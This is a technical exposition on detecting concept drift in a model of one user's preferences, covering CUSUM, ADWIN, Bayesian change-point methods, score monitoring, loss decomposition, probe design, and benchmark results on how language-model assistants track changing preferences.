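Virtual drift is a change in P(X), how often different situations arise. Real drift is a change in P(Y given X), how the person responds to a given situation. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists many other names for both, including "covariate shift" for virtual drift. Both can happen at once. Yu, Shaker and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring the Discrepancy between Conditional Distributions* that, on one standard measure of distance, real drift equals the total change minus virtual drift.

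Suppose, as before, that Mara wants a short answer to 98% of her household questions and 10% of her work questions. If a new job raises the share of her questions that are about work from a tenth to a half, that is virtual drift. If she starts to want long answers about recipes, that is real drift.

In practice, whether a change looks like real drift depends on what the assistant records. If it records topics, the new job changes only P(X). If it doesn't, all her questions look alike, and the probability that she wants a short answer to "a question" falls from 0.89 to 0.54. The assistant would take this for real drift. *Black-Mamba*, a paper on forecasting (Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta, 2026), reserves the word "drift" for change that remains after a model has accounted for all the information it has. A weekly cycle, for example, stops looking like drift once the model has the day of the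 week as an input.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift is sudden if Mara's choices switch on the day she starts her job. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while and the new one becomes more common. She might want one long answer in ten in March, five in ten in April and nine in ten by June. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes gradual drift from incremental drift, in which the process itself changes a little at each step, for example when her preferred length creeps up from 50 words to 300. Drift is recurring if an earlier pattern returns, such as when she goes back to short answers at the end of a project.

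The boundaries are partly a matter of choice. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines abrupt drift using a maximum duration, which the analyst has to set. If Mara gives the assistant three signals a week, a change that takes her two days is sudden in practice, because at most one or two signals will fall within it.

### The cumulative sum test

In 1954, E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence of failure from one prediction to the next. The designer first chooses two miss rates, one expected while the predictions are working and one that would count as failure. For Mara, these could be 0.1 and 0.4. Each result then changes a running sum by the natural logarithm of a ratio, its probability at the failing rate divided by its probability at the normal rate:

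- A miss adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.386.
- A hit adds ln(0.6/0.9) = -0.405, so it lowers the sum.

The sum never goes below zero. Otherwise a long run of good predictions would push it so low that a later failure would take months to show. The test raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, here 4.

| Prediction | Result | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miss | +1.386 | 1.386 |
| 2 | Hit | -0.405 | 0.981 |
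| 3 | Miss | +1.386 | 2.367 |
| 4 | Miss | +1.386 | 3.753 |
| 5 | Miss | +1.386 | 5.139 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth prediction. These five results are about 170 times as probable at a miss rate of 0.4 as at 0.1, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 5.139. Mara's three long requests in a row would also have been enough to set off the alarm, since three misses add up to 4.16.

While the predictions are working, the sum falls by an average of 0.23 per prediction or stays at zero. Once the miss rate is 0.4, it rises by an average of 0.31. An older method, the Shewhart chart, tests each new result on its own. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that this loses the information in earlier results. Because each result is only a hit or a miss, an assistant using the chart would have to react to every miss or to none.

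CUSUM works best when the failure resembles the one it was designed to detect. With these settings, the sum tends to rise only if the miss rate is above about 0.23. If Mara's miss rate doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the alarm would depend on a chance cluster of misses and take roughly 50 predictions.

### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold detects a change sooner but also raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated measurements whose average shifts very slightly after the 500th. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 measurements later, but with a threshold of 1, it raises a false alarm at measurement 112.

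For Mara, with a threshold of 4, the test detects a rise in the miss rate to 0.4 after about 12 predictions on average. That assumes the sum was at zero when the rate rose, which *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows is the worst case for CUSUM. If nothing changes, the test raises a false alarm about once in 455 predictions.

Reducing false alarms delays the detection of a real change. When false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly the natural logarithm of the average time between them, divided by the average evidence from each prediction after the change (0.31 here). Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds ln(10)/0.31, or about seven predictions, to the delay.

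No test can avoid this trade-off. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, no test with a fixed rate of false alarms has the shortest delay for every moment of change. In 1971 Lorden proposed judging tests by their worst-case delay instead. By that standard, no test beats CUSUM if the results are independent and the designer knows both miss rates.

These numbers are discouraging for a user who supplies only three signals a week. A delay of 12 predictions then takes four weeks, which is acceptable if Mara's new wish lasts for an eight-month project. If the wish lasts only until a two-week deadline, it would often have passed before the alarm. A false alarm once in 455 predictions means one about every three years, so if a preference of this kind really changes only once in ten years, about three quarters of the alarms will be false. An assistant that ran the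 same test on 20 of her preferences, with three signals a week for each, would raise a false alarm about every eight weeks.

Tests based on misses also require the right answer for each prediction, which *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) describes as costly to obtain. When a reply is too short, Mara may look elsewhere without saying anything. If the assistant counts her silence as a hit, it will undercount its misses. Some detectors monitor only the inputs, so they don't need answers, but they cannot detect a change in how she responds to the same questions.

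Her signals may not be independent either. Three long requests in one afternoon about the same contract are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and a test that counts them separately will raise more false alarms than its designer intended. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes a dilemma in which dependence limits how much a short period can reveal, but looking at a longer period doesn't help if the process has changed in the meantime.

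Waiting for evidence to build up before updating a model may reduce accuracy only slightly, at least in forecasting. Soriano and colleagues compared a model that updated its memory after every observation with one that kept a fading sum of recent surprises and updated only when the sum crossed a threshold. On simulated data with drift, the model that always updated had squared errors only about 0.3% lower on average. But the data were long streams of numbers, and a person supplies far fewer observations.

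### Adaptive windows

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which, unlike CUSUM, does not require the designer to specify what failure looks like. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, recording each miss as 1 and each hit as 0. After each new result, it splits the window at different points into an older and a newer part and compares their miss rates. If the rates differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. Otherwise, the window keeps growing. The threshold is higher when either part is short, because miss rates vary more by chance in short stretches.

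Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often the method raises false alarms and how often it fails to detect real changes. The designer doesn't have to guess how quickly a user is likely to change, because the window shrinks after a change and grows while the miss rate is steady.

ADWIN detects changes more slowly than CUSUM. Suppose 10 of the last 100 predictions about Mara were misses, and the miss rate then rises to 40%. ADWIN could use a simple threshold based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray by chance, to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% across all possible cuts. It would then need about 100 new predictions to detect the rise, or about eight months at three a week. CUSUM needs about 12 because its designer has already specified the change to look for. A less cautious threshold would make ADWIN faster but weaken its guarantee against false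 alarms.

ADWIN also forgets automatically, which suits a person who has changed but throws away good evidence if the model merely lacked a feature.

### Bayesian change-point detection

CUSUM and ADWIN give only a yes-or-no alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) instead describes a method that calculates a probability for every possible "run length", the number of observations (here, Mara's choices) since the last change.

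1. For each possible run length, the assistant keeps a probability and a tally of her choices since that run began.
2. When she makes a new choice, the assistant works out how probable that choice was according to each tally.
3. Each run may now continue or end. The probability that it ends is the hazard rate, which is 1/50 if preferences change once in 50 choices on average.
4. The assistant multiplies these probabilities together, rescales them so that they sum to 1, and adds the new choice to the tallies.

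Suppose Mara has made ten choices, nine of them for short answers, and has not changed so far. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/50 and all rates of short answers are equally likely after a change. If she now asks for three long answers in a row, the probability that she has changed is 38%. A fourth raises it to 60%.

If the earlier record contains 100 choices, 90 of them short, three long requests are enough to raise the probability to 80%. The larger record makes it less likely that 0.9 was a poor estimate to begin with. The method therefore partly separates a change from estimation error, which a CUSUM with a fixed normal rate of 0.1 cannot do.

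However, the answer depends heavily on the hazard rate. If preferences change only once in 500 choices, the 80% drops to 27%. The designer can hardly estimate the rate from Mara's own record, which may contain one change or none, and so has to rely on evidence about other people, such as repeated surveys.

An assistant that uses this method can average the predictions for all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, without first deciding whether a change has happened. After ten choices followed by three requests for long answers, the average gives a probability of about 0.5 that the next request will be for a long answer.

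Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements from drilling a well, daily stock returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters. In the drilling data, the run length dropped to zero where the average level changed abruptly. Their method assumes that the level after each change is independent of the level before it. This seems less plausible for people. If Mara goes back to preferring short answers after a project, the method has to relearn that preference from scratch.

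### Monitoring the score

A person's responses can change without making an assistant's predictions miss more often. Suppose half of Mara's questions come in the morning and half in the evening, and she wants short answers 80% of the time in both. An assistant that always predicts "short" misses 20% of the time. If she then starts wanting short answers 95% of the time in the evening and 65% of the time in the morning, the assistant still misses 20% of the time, so a test that counts misses won't detect the change.

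*Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020), by Zhang, Bui and Apley, proposes monitoring the model's "score" instead. This has nothing to do with the scores in the choice rule. It is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, and each number shows in which direction, and how strongly, a new observation would push that parameter if someone refitted the model. In a model based on the choice rule, the number for an input's weight is

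(y - p) × x

where y is 1 for a short choice and 0 for a long one, p is the predicted probability of a short choice, and x is the input. Let x be 1 in the evening and -1 in the morning. While Mara's rate is 80% at both times, the pushes cancel out and the average is zero. After the change, evening choices give an average of 0.95 - 0.8 = 0.15, and morning choices give (0.65 - 0.8) × (-1), which is also 0.15. The average is now 0.15 and no longer zero, which reveals the change.

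To detect such a shift, the method keeps a moving average of the scores, weighted toward recent observations. It raises an alarm when this average is further from zero than it would normally be.

Wu and Apley (2026) prove in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* that the method does not require a correct model. Even a misspecified model has some parameter setting that fits the data best. The score, averaged over all the data, measures how the fit would change if the parameters moved slightly. It is the slope of the fit, so it is zero at the best setting, as at the top of a hill. If the process changes in a way that moves the best setting, the average score at the old setting is no longer zero, and with enough data the moving average will show this. The proof assumes that the slope is zero only at the best setting.

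For example, a model of Mara that doesn't take topic as an input fits best when it predicts 0.89, her overall rate of short choices. That prediction is wrong for nearly every question, but the average score is still zero. If her overall rate falls to 0.54, the average score becomes 0.54 - 0.89 = -0.35.

The theorem guarantees eventual detection, but not quick detection. Wu and Apley point out that to keep false alarms to one in a thousand, the 2020 method needs far more than 1,000 observations just to set its threshold. Mara would take over six years to provide even 1,000. Wu and Apley reduce the requirement by resampling the data that trained the model, but the method probably still suits models that learn from many users better than a model of one person. It also needs a model with numerical parameters, so it cannot monitor a written note such as "prefers short answers".

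### An alarm is not a diagnosis

The theorem covers any change that moves the best-fitting parameters, and a change in either the person or the situations can move them. Two hypothetical versions of Mara each have an assistant that has no input for topic and always predicts "short". Both versions start with Mara's old preferences and her old mix of questions, nine in ten of them about the household.

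The first Mara gets the new job, which lowers her overall rate of short choices from 0.89 to 0.54 without changing her preferences. The second Mara asks the same mix of questions as before, but wants short answers to 59% of her household questions, down from 98%. Her overall rate also falls to 0.54 (0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.1).

The first case is virtual drift that exposes an old error, and the second is a changed person. In both cases, the assistant's misses rise from 11% to 46%, and the average score is -0.35. If the choices are independent, CUSUM will raise its alarm equally soon on average in both cases, ADWIN will cut its window in the same way, and the Bayesian method will give the same probabilities of a change.

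A correct model can set off some of these alarms too. Suppose the first assistant had recorded topics and learned both rates exactly. It would predict "short" for household questions and miss 2% of the time, and "long" for work questions and miss 10% of the time. The new job would raise its overall miss rate from 2.8% to 6%, only because Mara would ask more work questions and is less predictable about them. A sensitive test for misses would eventually raise an alarm, although the model is correct and Mara hasn't changed. The average score would stay at zero, because a correct model's average score is zero in every situation and therefore in any mix of situations.

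Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer call the connection between a model's errors and drift loose, and recommend monitoring the data directly to learn about the drift itself. For Mara, that means recording the topics of her questions, so that the assistant could check whether she still wants short answers about recipes.

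## Evidence that separates a changed person from a mistaken model

After an alarm, an assistant can test whether Mara changed by going back over her old choices. If one better model would have predicted both the old choices and the new ones, the assistant needn't suppose that she changed. If no reasonable model predicts both, she probably did. This test needs a record of what each question was about, so a tally of ninety short answers in a hundred or a note of "prefers short answers" isn't enough. If the assistant has kept her old questions, it can label them by topic now, even if nobody thought about topic at the time.

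### One model for both periods

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, give a mathematical form to this idea. They start with a class of models, H, which contains every model the designer is willing to consider, and a loss, which measures how badly a model predicts. They then define two kinds of drift between an old period and a new one:

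- In strong model drift, no model in H does well in both periods. There is a margin C, greater than zero, such that every model exceeds the lowest loss possible within H by more than C in at least one of the periods.
- In weak model drift, some model that was as good as any in the old period exceeds the lowest possible loss by more than C in the new one.

Suppose Mara's old questions were all about the household. The models "always short" and "short about the household, long about work" would have predicted her choices equally well. When she starts asking about work, only the first model fails. This is weak drift without strong drift, and it is what happens when the assistant has picked the wrong model. Hinder and colleagues prove that strong drift always implies weak drift, and that the two coincide if only one model fits the old data best. So the assistant could make this mistake only because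 Mara's old record included no questions about work.

The definitions compare each model with the best one available in the same period, because a model's errors can rise even when no better model exists. If Mara becomes more erratic and makes short choices 70% of the time instead of 90%, the assistant is wrong three times as often, but "short" is still the best prediction. Hinder and colleagues show that the lowest achievable error must have stayed the same for a rise in a model's errors to be a reliable sign that retraining would help.

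### How the class of models affects the answer

In the example where Mara wants short answers to 98% of her household questions and 10% of her work questions, her new job raises the share of work questions from a tenth to a half. If H contains only models with a single rate of short choices, the best rate is 0.89 before the job and 0.54 after it. With squared error as the loss, a model that predicts r exceeds the lowest loss by (r - 0.89)² in the old period and (r - 0.54)² in the new one. The best compromise, 0.715, exceeds it by about 0.03 in both. No single rate does better in both periods, so there is strong drift even though Mara hasn't changed. If the designer adds topic to the models, one of them fits both periods exactly and the drift disappears.

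A model may have the right inputs and still be unable to represent what a person wants. Suppose Mara wants long answers about the household in the evening and about work in the morning, and short ones otherwise. Her old questions were all about the household and her new ones are all about work. A model that only adds an effect of topic to an effect of time cannot represent this pattern. It learns from the household questions that evenings mean long answers, then has to learn the reverse from the work questions. Hinder and colleagues use a case of this form to prove that a change in situations alone can cause strong drift for linear models. It cannot do so for decision trees and other flexible models.

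They also prove that if H can approximate any continuous function of the recorded features, strong drift occurs exactly when there is real drift. A failed backward test would then mean that Mara responds differently to the same recorded situation. But the record leaves out part of her situation, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) attributes changes of this kind to hidden context. *When Shift Happens* (2025) reports signs of shifting hidden causes in real datasets.

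A class of models can also be too broad. If the inputs include the date, or any feature that changed permanently when the failures began, some model will fit both periods whatever Mara does, and the test can never detect a change in her. The designer should therefore choose the allowed features before looking at the failures, and favour ones that come and go.

Hinder and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on eleven datasets in which they controlled the drift. When the responses had changed, models trained on a mixture of data from before and after the change did worse than models trained without drift. When only the situations had changed, there was usually no clear difference. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour models gained the most from the extra data, while the linear models gained nothing. Whether a model fits both periods well is therefore evidence about the person only if the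 model is flexible enough to do so when a good fit exists.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy

The backward test gives a yes or a no, but a fall in accuracy can come partly from new situations and partly from new responses. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, estimate how much each contributes. To measure the effect of new responses, they hold the mix of situations fixed and compare the model's errors in the two periods. This works only for situations that occur in both, so they construct a shared mix that gives the most weight to situations common in both periods. If a situation makes up a share p of the old data and q of the new, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q). The rise in errors is then the sum of three terms:

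1. The rise from moving from the old mix to the shared mix, with the old responses. It is large if hard situations that the model had already met have become more common.
2. The rise from replacing the old responses with the new ones, within the shared mix.
3. The rise from moving from the shared mix to the new mix, with the new responses. It is large if the model does badly in situations that used to be rare or absent.

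If Mara gets a new job, the shared mix is 79% household and 21% work. An assistant that always predicts "short" is wrong 11% of the time in the old mix, 20% in the shared mix and 46% in the new mix. Of the 35-point rise, 9 points come from the first term, none from the second and 26 from the third. If Mara instead asks the same mix of questions but has come to want long answers about the household, all 35 points come from the second term, so this method can distinguish the two cases, which no alarm could do.

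It can do so only if the assistant recorded topics. Without them, the whole rise counts as changed responses in both cases. Cai and colleagues used census data to demonstrate this problem. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict who has a job, deliberately leaving out education, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Their method attributed 6.3 of the 8.4 points lost to changed responses. But when they added education and retrained the model, still using only West Virginia data, it reached 70% in Maryland. Much of the loss attributed to changed responses therefore came from leaving out education.

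The division works well when the feature is present. Cai and colleagues trained another model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on everyone. The method attributed 17.2 points to unfamiliar situations and almost none to changed responses.

The way a model describes situations also affects whether a drop in its performance is attributed to new situations or to changed responses. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of satellite images, both trained on pictures taken before 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 onwards. Nearly all of the ordinary classifier's drop came from new situations. The other classifier had learned to describe images in a way that made the two periods look alike, and most of its drop came from changed responses. Similarly, an assistant that sorts Mara's questions into very broad topics could mistake a change in what she asks for a change in what she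 likes.

The method is valid only if some of the same kinds of examples occur in both periods. Cai and colleagues check for this overlap by training a classifier to predict which period each example came from, and they give more weight to examples whose period is hard to predict. If Mara asked only about recipes until March and only about contracts since, the classifier would always be right and there would be nothing to compare. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) uses a related comparison in an alarm that should ignore changes explained by a shift in recorded context.

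### Working through a record

Most records of one person are too small to divide a loss precisely, but a few choices can be enough to separate two definite explanations. Suppose Mara's record contains 20 choices from before the failures and 10 from after. She chose the short answer 17 times in the first 20 and 3 times in the last 10. The two explanations, with rounder rates than before, are:

- Mara changed. Her probability of choosing the short answer fell from 0.9 to 0.2 for every topic.
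- The model lacked topic. Her probability has always been 0.9 for household questions and 0.2 for work questions.

Each explanation gives a probability to each part of the record.

| Questions | Short choices | Probability if she changed | Probability if topic was missing | Ratio in favour of missing topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, household | 17 of 18 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 1 |
| Old, work | 0 of 2 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 64 |
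| New, household | 2 of 2 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 20.25 |
| New, work | 1 of 8 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 1 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 1,296 to 1 in favour of the missing topic. Even an assistant that began with odds of ten to one in favour of a change should end up at about 130 to 1 against it. The ratio comes entirely from four choices, the two old ones about work and the two new ones about the household, because the other 26 are equally probable under both explanations.

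The ratio of 1,296 to 1 is somewhat high because it assumes that the assistant knew the rates in advance. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the ratio is 684 to 1. If Mara asked each informative pair of questions in a single sitting, it may be safer to count each pair as one choice, which reduces the 1,296 to 36. Searching through many features for one that fits also lowers the ratio. If topic was one of 100 features that the assistant considered equally likely to matter, and none of the others fits, the 1,296 becomes about 13.

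Without the four informative choices, the ratio is 1 to 1. More work questions won't change this, because a short choice has a probability of 0.2 under both explanations. Mara could use the assistant at her new job for a year without revealing why its predictions failed.

One household question would help a great deal. If she picks the short answer, the odds of a missing topic are multiplied by 4.5 (0.9/0.2). If she picks the long one, the odds of a change are multiplied by 8 (0.8/0.1). Starting from even odds, two short choices bring the probability of a missing topic to 95%, and two long ones bring the probability of a change to 98%. One of each leaves odds of only 1.8 to 1 in favour of a change, so the assistant would need to ask again.

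### Other signs

Failures that begin just after a life event, such as a new job or a baby, may mean that the person has changed. They may also mean that the model was already wrong, because a life event brings new questions that can expose an old mistake. The timing is therefore good evidence that the failures are not noise, but it is fairly weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

The pattern after the event is more useful. Suppose Mara's preferences are fixed, and she wants short answers to 10% of her work questions and 98% of the rest. An assistant that always predicts "short" will then have a miss rate of 0.02 + 0.88w, where w is the share of her questions that are about work. That rate should be about 28% when three questions in ten are about work and 46% when half are. If it keeps rising after the mix has settled, something other than the mix is causing the rise. If she goes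 back to short answers whenever a project ends, a fixed preference that depends on projects is more plausible than a new change of taste each time.

Related preferences that change together suggest a common cause. If Mara has come to value thoroughness, she may also want more sources and more examples. But the same pattern could appear if the model leaves out topic, because people may want all of these things at work. The pattern suggests that Mara has changed only if it also appears outside work, such as in her questions about recipes. If her ratings of everything move by about the same amount, she may be using the scale differently.

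Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy studied where prediction errors appear after a partial change in users' preferences. They flipped preferences, then compared the size of the errors with how strongly users had said they cared about eight qualities. In 1,355 cases, errors were larger when users had stated stronger preferences for helpfulness, fluency or factuality, but not for creativity or values. Uneven errors are therefore compatible with a real change and don't by themselves show that the model is missing a feature. Because the researchers made the changes, the result doesn't show which preferences tend to change together in real people.

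Old errors with a pattern are better evidence, because they predate the supposed change. The assistant missed 3 of Mara's first 20 choices, including the only two about work. If the misses had fallen at random, they would have included both work questions only 1.6% of the time. But an assistant that checked 100 irrelevant features of the same kind would still find, on average, one or two patterns this striking. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches more formally, testing whether any subgroup of cases has had a large loss of accuracy and then whether a shift in particular variables can explain it.

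If the model starts failing for many users in the same week, the cause is probably something they share, such as an update that made the assistant's answers shorter. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a similar effect in the centre's US surveys, which moved from telephone interviews to an online panel between about 2014 and 2020. Some trends shifted as a result, especially on sensitive topics such as personal finances, and the centre now warns readers when a trend may reflect the new method. Major news can also change many people's preferences at once, so it helps to compare users who received the update with users who did not. If the model fails for users at different times, but in each case soon after the user starts a new job, it probably lacks an input that it needs for all of them.

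### Choosing a probe

The best probe is a question on which the explanations disagree. Statisticians measure this by expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer would reduce uncertainty about which explanation is right. In the notation of Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024), in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, the gain from a test d is

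U(d) = E[log(p(v given y, d) / p(v))]

where v is the unknown, here which explanation is true, and y is the person's answer. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit would settle a question with even odds. For Mara, a work question has a gain of zero and a household question has a gain of 0.40 bits.

An unpredictable answer is not necessarily informative. If Mara has never cared which of two fonts the assistant uses, her choice between them is as unpredictable as a coin toss and is no evidence of why the predictions failed. *BED-LLM* (2025) compared ways of choosing questions on 200 simulated users with different tastes in film. A language model made better recommendations when it chose questions by expected information gain than when it looked for unpredictable answers or asked whatever it judged best.

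The assistant also has to be clear about what it needs to find out. *GUIDE* (2026) compares several types of question, including choices between pairs and requests for a general rule, by how much each should reduce uncertainty about the person's ranking of the options. That suits an assistant that needs to make a good recommendation now. But a question about contracts could reveal a lot about Mara's current ranking without showing whether that ranking is new.

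Valentin and colleagues tested the approach on 326 people, who repeatedly chose among three options with unknown chances of paying out. The researchers wanted to know which of three models best described each person's strategy. The method chose extreme tests, such as one in which two options always paid and the third never did. Switching between the two sure winners doesn't raise the payout, so it may reflect boredom or curiosity about small differences between them. This switching is harder to spot when the payouts are random. The extreme tests identified people's strategies with less uncertainty than more typical tests did.

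The best-fitting model also depended on the test. A model in which people tend to repeat or avoid their last choice best fitted 45% of participants under the chosen tests, compared with 14% under the typical tests. Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may have adapted their strategies to the test, which none of the models allowed for. An assistant with only two explanations of Mara also risks missing the right one. If she just picks whichever answer appears first, a single probe will still favour one of the two. Several different probes, with the order of the answers shuffled, would be more likely to show that both are wrong.

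A probe can also fail because a hidden condition is still present. Suppose the alternative to a changed preference is that Mara now works to deadlines. If she has one all week and wants fuller answers to everything until it passes, she will choose the long answer about recipes on Tuesday under either explanation. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* describes the same problem in medicine. A drug may seem to work less well because patients have become resistant to it, or because doctors are now treating sicker patients. Even deliberately giving the drug to everyone doesn't separate the two if severity is unknown, since the average result depends on how sick the patients are:

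P(y given do(X)) = sum over c of P(y given X, c) × P(c)

Here do(X) means deliberately setting the treatment, and c is the hidden cause. The result for patients of a given severity changes only if the drug's effect has changed. For Mara, this means offering the recipe probe on a day when she has no deadline, or at least finding out whether she has one.

### Wording the probe

"Have you started to prefer longer answers?" is a poor probe because it relies on Mara's memory of her old preferences, which may be wrong, and suggests the answer. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* found that people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, whether they answer with true or false, a rating on an agreement scale, or a probability. Pew Research Center recommends offering a choice between alternatives instead. A better probe would be, "Here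 are two answers to your question about freezing soup. Which would you rather have?"

Including a reason in a question can change the answer. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew they favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did so when the question mentioned the possibility of thousands of US casualties. An assistant asking whether someone prefers long or short answers should therefore avoid calling the long ones "more thorough" or the short ones "quicker". It should also ask about one thing at a time, since a yes to "longer answers with more sources" could refer to the length or the sources.

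Earlier questions can also affect a person's answer. In December 2008, 88% of people told Pew they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if it had just asked them about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% otherwise. If the assistant first asks Mara about her new job, she may answer the recipe question with work in mind, so it would be better to ask the recipe question first.

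An open question is useful when the assistant may not have thought of the right explanation. After the 2008 election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When it offered five issues, 58% chose the economy and only 8% named something that wasn't on the list. When voters answered in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% named something that wasn't among those five. Similarly, a person asked "What was missing from that answer?" might mention a reader or a purpose that neither explanation includes. However, a choice between two answers is easier to compare with the old record.

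The wording and setting should stay the same for that comparison. When Pew wants to measure change, it repeats its questions word for word. An assistant can come closest to testing the strict definition of a preference change by showing Mara an old question with the same two answers, but she may no longer care how to freeze soup. It may work better to wait until she next asks about cooking, then offer both a short and a long answer in random order. She has to make one extra choice, but she gets an answer she wants.

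### When both explanations are true

Mara may always have wanted long answers about work and recently come to like longer answers about the household too. In this example, she has made ten new household choices, five of them short, and the rest of her record is as before. One explanation is that her preference for short answers fell to 0.2 everywhere. Another is that it is fixed at 0.9 for the household and 0.2 for work. A third combines the two, with her work preference fixed at 0.2 and her household preference falling from 0.9 to 0.5. Before any penalty for its extra number, the combined explanation is about 165 times as probable as fixed preferences and about 600 times as probable as a change everywhere. An assistant that tested only the first two would have favoured fixed preferences by about 3.6 to 1, although neither fits the record well.

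Dividing the loss of accuracy can show how much comes from changed responses and how much from a new mix of questions. If Mara's new job raises her share of work questions to a half, and her rate of short choices about the household falls from 98% to 59%, the miss rate rises by about 55 points. The method of Cai and colleagues attributes about 31 of these to changed responses and 24 to the new mix. The split depends on which mix the assistant uses to compare responses, since using the old mix would attribute 35 points to changed responses and using the new mix only 20. All three splits still attribute a substantial part of the rise to each cause.

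The assistant also needs to know which responses changed. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a method that identifies the features behind a change in responses, even when those features aren't known in advance. For Mara, it might show that her answers about cooking have changed but not her answers about work.

Both explanations appear to be true of the fall in smoking in Britain. Adams and colleagues found that higher prices could not explain the fall on their own, and they looked outside the purchase data for signs that tastes had also changed. In 1984, 45% of more educated people and 40% of less educated people believed that smoking causes heart disease. By 1996, the figures were 83% and 72%. The more educated group, in which this belief spread more, also showed the larger estimated change in taste, at least among light and moderate smokers.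 Adams and colleagues treat this as suggestive and leave a formal test to later work. As with the shoppers who read about cholesterol, new information may explain the shift without any change of preference in the strict sense.

Both explanations can also be true at once, and new choices will not reveal this. Perhaps Mara used to want short answers about everything, including work, and now wants long ones about work only. Topic would then be the right feature, but it would have begun to matter only recently. Her present choices would be the same if topic had always mattered and the model had simply lacked it, so a household probe cannot separate the two cases. Her two old choices about work can, because she chose the long answer both times, which is 64 times as probable if she always wanted long answers about work as it is if she once wanted short ones. Without those two choices, the assistant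 could still predict her correctly today, but it would have to rely on her memory to learn what she used to want at work.

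## How language-model assistants handle users who change

Language-model assistants rarely compare explanations in this way. They read a person's past conversations, or notes on them, and write a reply. With a user like Mara, the assistant can miss a change and keep sending three-line answers after she has come to want ten lines. It can change its answers needlessly, for instance because she once wondered aloud about longer ones. Or it can apply a preference in the wrong context and send her a long, work-style answer about boiling an egg. Several tests from 2026 measure these errors, mostly with simulated users whose true preferences the researchers know.

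### Changes that a user only implies

Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people for HorizonBench, which tests whether assistants miss changes in a user's preferences. A program sets a simulated user's preferences and the life events that change them, and language models then write matching conversations that span six months. The user mentions each event without stating the new preference, though later conversations sometimes show it. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant should give her a framework.

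The test has 4,245 questions about 360 users, each with a history about as long as a 400-page book. For each question, a model picks one of five replies, which differ only in the preference they fit. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the original preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history, so a model that makes little use of the history can do worse than chance.

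If wrong answers were spread evenly, 25% of them would serve the original preference. The models averaged 29.2%, and all were above 25%. Every model was also less accurate about changed preferences than about unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points.

Both effects are small. About seven in ten wrong answers fit neither the current preference nor the original one, and the models were right about unchanged preferences only 27.9% of the time, so most of their errors did not come from relying on an old preference. The tendency to favour outdated preferences also depends on which model wrote the conversations. Outdated preferences accounted for 38.2% of wrong answers when OpenAI's o3 wrote the conversations, but only 25.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did and 24.6% when Gemini 3 Flash did. Almost all the evidence for this tendency therefore comes from o3's conversations, which supplied less than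 a quarter of the questions. The evidence for the gap in accuracy is stronger, since the gap was between 2.5 and 2.9 points whichever model wrote the conversations.

### One sentence that states the change

A model can miss a change because it doesn't find the evidence in a long history or because it doesn't infer the change from that evidence. To find out which, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the relevant conversations: those that showed the old preference, the one that mentioned the event, and any that later showed the new preference. They tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

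| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history was not the main problem. But accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points when the user added one sentence saying how her preference had changed after the event. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked nearly as well, so the models were not just matching words. They could use the change when told about it, but often failed to infer it from the event.

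Even with that sentence, GPT-6 Astra was wrong about half the time. Misreading the replies probably explains only some of these errors, because in a separate check the model correctly named the preference behind a single reply 82% of the time.

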